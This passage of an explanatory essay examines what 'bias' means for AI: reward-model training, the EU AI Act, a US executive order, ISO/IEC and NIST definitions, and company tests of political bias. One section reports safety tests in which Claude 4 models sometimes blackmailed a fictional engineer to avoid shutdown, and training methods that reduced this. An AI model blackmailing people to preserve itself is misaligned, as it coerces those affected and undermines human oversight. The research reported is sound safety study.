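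These models came from several developers, so the raters might have caused the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical ratings and settings. The gap narrowed during training, but with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped shrinking a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to shrink it substantially, and that still did not close the gap between either model and a third built on Qwen. Another team's Llama and Gemma models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

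Both models in a pair were trained on the same ratings, so the raters' leanings cannot explain why the models differ. At least one model, and perhaps both, must depart from what the raters would have said. The experiment doesn't show which, because nobody asked the raters whether love is greater than freedom. It also doesn't show that the raters were representative, which would require comparing their answers with those of the people the chatbot serves. Christian and colleagues mention that earlier researchers found political bias in reward models but did not determine its source. Their own results mean that a developer who finds such a bias should not assume it came from the raters.

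The original language model has a second influence when a company uses the reward model to train a chatbot. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

its probability before training × e^(β × reward),

where β sets how much the reward counts. This has the same form as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior. So the leanings of the original model can enter both through the prior and through the reward.

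### How trained values generalise

A company can also train a model directly on examples of good behaviour, but many different rules will fit the same examples. If a model refuses to blackmail anyone in a thousand training stories, it may have learned to respect people, or only to refuse in stories like those.

Earlier tests placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples with Anthropic's own reward model worked even worse, probably because that model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

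They then rewrote the training answers so that the AI more often explained its ethical reasons for behaving well. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text. A different dataset, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, although the advice looked much less like the tests.

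Mitchell's point about the need for inductive bias applies to these results. In both sets of dilemmas the AI made the right choice, so the choices alone could not determine which rule the model would learn. The added reasons probably helped by making a narrow rule such as "refuse in this kind of story" fit the text less well. Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that where safety training leaves gaps, a model relies on its "pretraining prior", the expectations about AI behaviour it learned from earlier text, including science fiction. In one of the tests, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name.

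They tested this explanation by changing the prior. They trained a model on fictional stories about AIs behaving well before its usual training on conversations. None of the stories were aimed at blackmail or the other test dilemmas. The model misbehaved significantly less often, although the later training was the same. With a larger collection that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

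This is an engineered inductive bias, like the assumption about shapes in Le Cun's digit reader, but it concerns what an AI should do. Its designers chose the stories because they approved of the behaviour in them, so the ethical judgement is explicit. Only testing can show whether the stories make a model behave well in new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

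## Bias in law, technical standards and tests of political neutrality

Governments and standards bodies now tell companies what to do about bias in AI, so they have had to choose among the meanings of the word. A company can lose a contract or pay a fine depending on which meaning they choose. Their texts are easier to interpret if the reader asks what is departing from a standard, what that standard is, and what the departure is averaged over.

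### When every classification is a bias

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the broadest definition of bias: a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". "Treatment" covers perceiving, representing and predicting as well as deciding. Bias in this sense is a departure from how other things are treated. The definition does not specify what to average over, though "systematic" implies a pattern across many cases.

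Under the ISO/IEC definition, a bank's program is biased if it regularly approves one kind of applicant and rejects another. ISO/IEC accept this and add that classifiers "cannot function without bias", because treating all subgroups equally would mean giving every case the same label. Tom Mitchell similarly argued that learners need an inductive bias, but his reason was that their training data don't determine the labels of unseen cases. A program given the correct answer for every applicant would need no inductive bias, but it would still be biased in the ISO/IEC sense, because it would treat future defaulters differently from everyone else.

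Because ISO/IEC define bias so broadly, they also distinguish "desired" bias, which a system needs to meet its objectives, from "unwanted" bias, which is not intended in those objectives. Read literally, this means that whether a bias is desired depends on whoever sets the objectives. If a landlord set out to exclude an ethnic group, a program that did so would have a desired bias. One could still object that the program was unfair, but ISO/IEC decline to define fairness because, they say, it varies between cultures, generations and political opinions.

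ISO/IEC's examples show why they distinguish bias from fairness. A university that hires only qualified people is biased towards them but can be fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased but unfair to the qualified ones. ISO/IEC also count it as a positive effect when developers make a hiring program favour one gender to compensate for its past underrepresentation in a profession. Some countries' laws may not allow this, so an employer could be sued for a bias that a technical standard classes as positive.

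### Three sources of bias, and the courts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts bias by its source. Its voluntary guidance, by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, has three categories:

- Systemic bias arises when institutions' procedures favour some social groups over others. It requires no prejudice, only "the majority following existing rules or norms".
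- Statistical and computational bias consists of errors that arise when a sample does not represent the population.
- Human bias consists of systematic errors in human thought, such as the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Each of the three kinds of bias is judged against a different standard. Statistical bias is a departure from the truth about a population, and human bias is a departure from sound reasoning. Identifying systemic bias requires a view about how institutions ought to treat groups, which the definition does not supply. No single score could therefore measure "AI bias" in all three senses. The statistical category is also broader than estimator bias, because it includes overfitting, which statisticians would usually count as variance.

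Schwartz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that American courts recognised two kinds of illegal discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse than similar people because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a group with such a trait. Federal agencies generally treated a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

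Suppose an employer interviews 10 of 20 male applicants and 7 of 20 female ones. The women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance. If another employer interviews 50 per cent of 100,000 men and 49 per cent of 100,000 women, the women's rate is 98 per cent of the men's, which passes the rule, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a plaintiff has to show that a gap is large as well as unlikely to be due to chance.

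Under disability law, an automated assessment can illegally "screen out" an individual applicant, whatever the average result for disabled applicants as a group. This can happen when the applicant does badly because of a disability and loses the job as a result. Schwartz and colleagues warn that a test comparing group averages may miss this kind of bias, and that closing the gap between groups will not necessarily prevent it.

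### The duty to examine data in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit or jobs, to look for bias. In the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, they must examine their training, validation and testing data for "possible biases" that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify.

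Here bias is a departure of the data from a standard. The article does not define "bias", but it limits the duty to biases with certain consequences, so the standard comes mostly from other laws, such as those against discrimination. A separate paragraph requires data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people the developer intends the system to be used on. Another requires the data to reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. The data for the self-driving car trained only on driving in Pittsburgh would fail that requirement.

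A lender could satisfy the rule on representative data and still have work to do, because accurate records may reflect past discrimination by employers.

These duties are law but do not apply yet. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, they were due to start in August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by these dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

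The amendment also changed the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias. European law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, health and political opinions, but unequal treatment is hard to detect without it. Suppose a bank rejects 30 per cent of reliable applicants from one ethnic group and 15 per cent from another of equal size. If the bank has no data on ethnicity, it can see only the overall rejection rate of 22.5 per cent.

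The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems. The article already applies, so that companies can prepare for the later duties. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in January 2026 to allow such processing only where strictly necessary. The final agreement restored that condition, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

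The bank must therefore show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be adequate. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep other parties from seeing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. To check later whether the bias had returned, it might have to collect the data again. Article 4a permits organisations outside the high-risk rules to look for bias but does not require them to.

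Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had a lighter duty since August 2025. Under Annex XI of the Act, their technical documentation must describe any "methods to detect identifiable biases" in their data. This requirement does not set a standard that the model has to meet.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality in US procurement

The American government has focused on political bias in the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

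The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. They must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Bias in this sense is a departure of the model's answer from the truth, or from the state of the evidence where the truth is unknown.

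Under the second principle, ideological neutrality, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. Either a model's answer or its developer's conduct can depart from this standard of neutrality.

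The order's examples show that the principles differ. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when asked for pictures. Those pictures were historically wrong, so they broke the first principle whatever the developer's motive. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. It treated similar requests differently without getting any facts wrong.

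The order's description of DEI blurs this difference. It includes "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which conflicts with truth-seeking by definition. It also includes incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which a model may need in order to summarise research accurately. NIST's guidance uses both concepts. A model that explained that guidance to a federal employee would be accurately describing a government document, so it would be odd to treat the explanation as manipulation.

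The order bans only "intentionally" encoding judgments, so the ban does not seem to cover political leanings that a model picks up by accident from its training text or from the people who rated its answers. The requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" might cover them. The rule is also less strict than its title suggests, because it exempts judgments that users can readily discover. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, so in this respect the rule is closer to a labelling requirement than to a ban.

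In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and Vought, the office's director, gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. Agencies can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which could include the EU's.

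The guidance treats the two principles separately in at least one case. According to a footnote, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The guidance sets no test or passing score, so it leaves open which prompts to average over. The principles still have some force, because agencies are to make compliance a condition of payment and can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model.

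Agencies have begun to apply the guidance. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, issued an acquisition letter about it in May 2026. The guidance does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

### How two companies measure political bias

If agencies rely on vendors' own tests, those tests will largely determine what "neutral" means in practice. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative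 version, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the country does not use its military.

In OpenAI's test of political bias, GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The grade is based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The reference answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity also scored above zero.

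A model can commit most of these faults without favouring either side. For example, a model that volunteered left-wing opinions in half of its answers and right-wing opinions in the other half would score as biased. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias, and that its method differs from what its talk of objectivity suggests. These objections are partly fair. The five faults do amount to a working definition, but they largely describe a code of conduct for discussing politics.

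OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. This rate covers answers on all subjects, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics and 5 per cent of those were biased, the overall rate would be only 0.005 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to discuss politics would need to know the rate for political answers.

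Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request written from opposing political positions, such as requests for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the model engaged equally with both. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

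In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic regards the differences among the top four as very small. It also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views, and Opus 4.1 did so most often, at 46 per cent. Refusals ranged from almost never for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4. The models all date from 2025, and Anthropic could not give them identical settings, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

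An even-handedness score does not show which side fared worse. Suppose a model fails 34 pairs out of 100. Its score could be the same whether it gave conservatives the weaker answer all 34 times or gave each side the weaker answer 17 times. In the first case it would have a clear political bias, while in the second it would be erratic but would not systematically favour either side.

Both companies used AI models as graders, and those graders may themselves be politically biased. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against others and found that it agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgments, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. High agreement shows that judgments vary little between graders, but not that they are unbiased, because two graders with the same leaning would also agree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political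 bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

### Neutral according to whom?

Independent researchers have used a different standard, users' opinions. Harrison (2025) reports a study in which Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors asked Americans about models' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats thought some of the most popular models leaned left. Many models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

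This finding is hard to dismiss because the two parties agree. If people simply saw bias in whatever they disagreed with, Democrats should have seen a slant to the right. The finding is compatible with high scores on Anthropic's test, because a model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when asked an open question. But a perceived slant is not always a fault, because an accurate answer may look partisan to everybody when the facts favour one party's claims.

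No test can cover every respect in which two answers might differ. Anthropic notes that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass. If a model's paired answers match in each of ten independent respects, such as length, tone and number of caveats, 95 per cent of the time, they will match in all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

Whether a model gives political sides equal space depends on which views count as sides. A model with 600 words to describe views on American healthcare could give 300 to each of the two main parties. Supporters of a fully government-run health service could ask to be counted as a third side, which would give each side 200 words, but conservatives could then complain that two thirds of the answer went to the left. Dividing the words by popular support would produce yet another result.

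This gives some support to Fabi and Hagendorff's claim that neutrality is a myth, but a developer can still choose one list of sides and publish it. Anthropic says that political bias has no agreed definition and that its own test mainly covers current American politics.

### A balanced answer that is wrong

Balance and accuracy can conflict when the evidence on a disputed question strongly favours one side. Climate scientists, for example, overwhelmingly think that human activity has caused most of the global warming since 1950, but the question still divides American politics. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that the evidence makes human causes 95 per cent probable. The table compares three ways a model might respond when users ask it to evaluate the evidence for human causes and for natural ones.

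| Response | Equally strong evidence for both sides? | Probability it suggests | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents three impressive studies for each side and says scientists are divided | Yes | 50% | 45 points |
| Explains the evidence for human causes, then the main objections and why few scientists accept them | No | 95% | None |
| Presents only the evidence for human causes and calls the matter certain | No | 100% | 5 points |

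Answers can be balanced and still badly wrong. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two answers in a pair have similar "strength of evidence". If one side has much stronger evidence, a model can make the two look equal only by exaggerating the weak case or leaving out part of the strong one. This matters less when a user asks for a persuasive essay, since the user expects it to be one-sided. But Anthropic's prompts also include requests to evaluate evidence, where the user wants to know how strong it is.

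Accuracy alone is not a sufficient test either. The third response is much closer to the truth than the first, but it doesn't explain what sceptics believe or why they are probably mistaken. A test of balance would detect this omission, which a check of the conclusion alone would mostly miss.

Both companies are aware of the problem. Anthropic's principles call for factual accuracy, and for multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, but its three scores do not measure accuracy. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so its grader could accept the second response. But the grader must decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is often what the political dispute is about. A developer that treated questions as settled too quickly could present its own political views as fact.

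It helps to separate the factual part of a question from the rest. Evidence about the causes of warming does not determine whether governments should tax carbon, because that also depends on how people weigh present costs against future harm. A model can therefore state the cause firmly and still present both sides of the tax debate. The same approach sometimes favours the other side of politics. Most economists think strict rent control reduces the supply of rented housing, and a model should tell users so, but tenants and landlords can still disagree about whether protecting existing tenants justifies the smaller supply.

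On this approach, the two principles in the American order are compatible, because truth-seeking applies to the factual part of an answer and neutrality applies to the rest. Accurately reporting evidence that favors one side is not manipulation. The risk is that an agency relying only on a score from paired prompts might reject the model that gives the second response and buy the one that gives the first.

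### Should the law define bias broadly or narrowly?

The main argument for a broad legal term is that harm can have causes lawmakers did not foresee. If the AI Act had defined bias as unrepresentative data, a bank with complete records could have complied while its program passed on the effects of past discrimination. A broad term also suits different uses, from medical devices to hiring. It makes evasion harder than a numerical threshold would, because a company can keep its selection rates just above the four-fifths threshold while still screening out people with disabilities.

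When bias is defined narrowly, companies know in advance what they have to do, which matters because standards of fairness conflict. The developer of a risk score usually cannot equalise both its error rates and the reliability of its ratings across groups, so a rule that only required the score to be "unbiased" would let a regulator find a violation whatever the developer did. A ban on bias as ISO/IEC defines it would outlaw classification itself. The risk of arbitrary enforcement is greatest for political bias, because the officials who judge whether a model is neutral belong to a government with political opinions. A vendor that fears losing its contracts might adjust its model to suit whoever is in power.

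The broad term is better for a duty to investigate, and the narrow one for a duty that carries penalties. Looking for too many kinds of bias takes a company some time, whereas punishing bias under a vague standard may be unjust and may teach the company to please the regulator. Article 10 instead limits both the search for biases and the measures against them to biases likely to cause certain kinds of harm, which gives companies some guidance although it leaves "bias" undefined. Under the American order, a vendor can lose a contract over "ideological dogmas", a much vaguer idea, although the disclosure option and the time allowed to correct violations soften the effect. Agencies could make the rule more predictable by publishing the prompts, grading instructions and passing score before a vendor signs, and by testing accuracy separately from balance.
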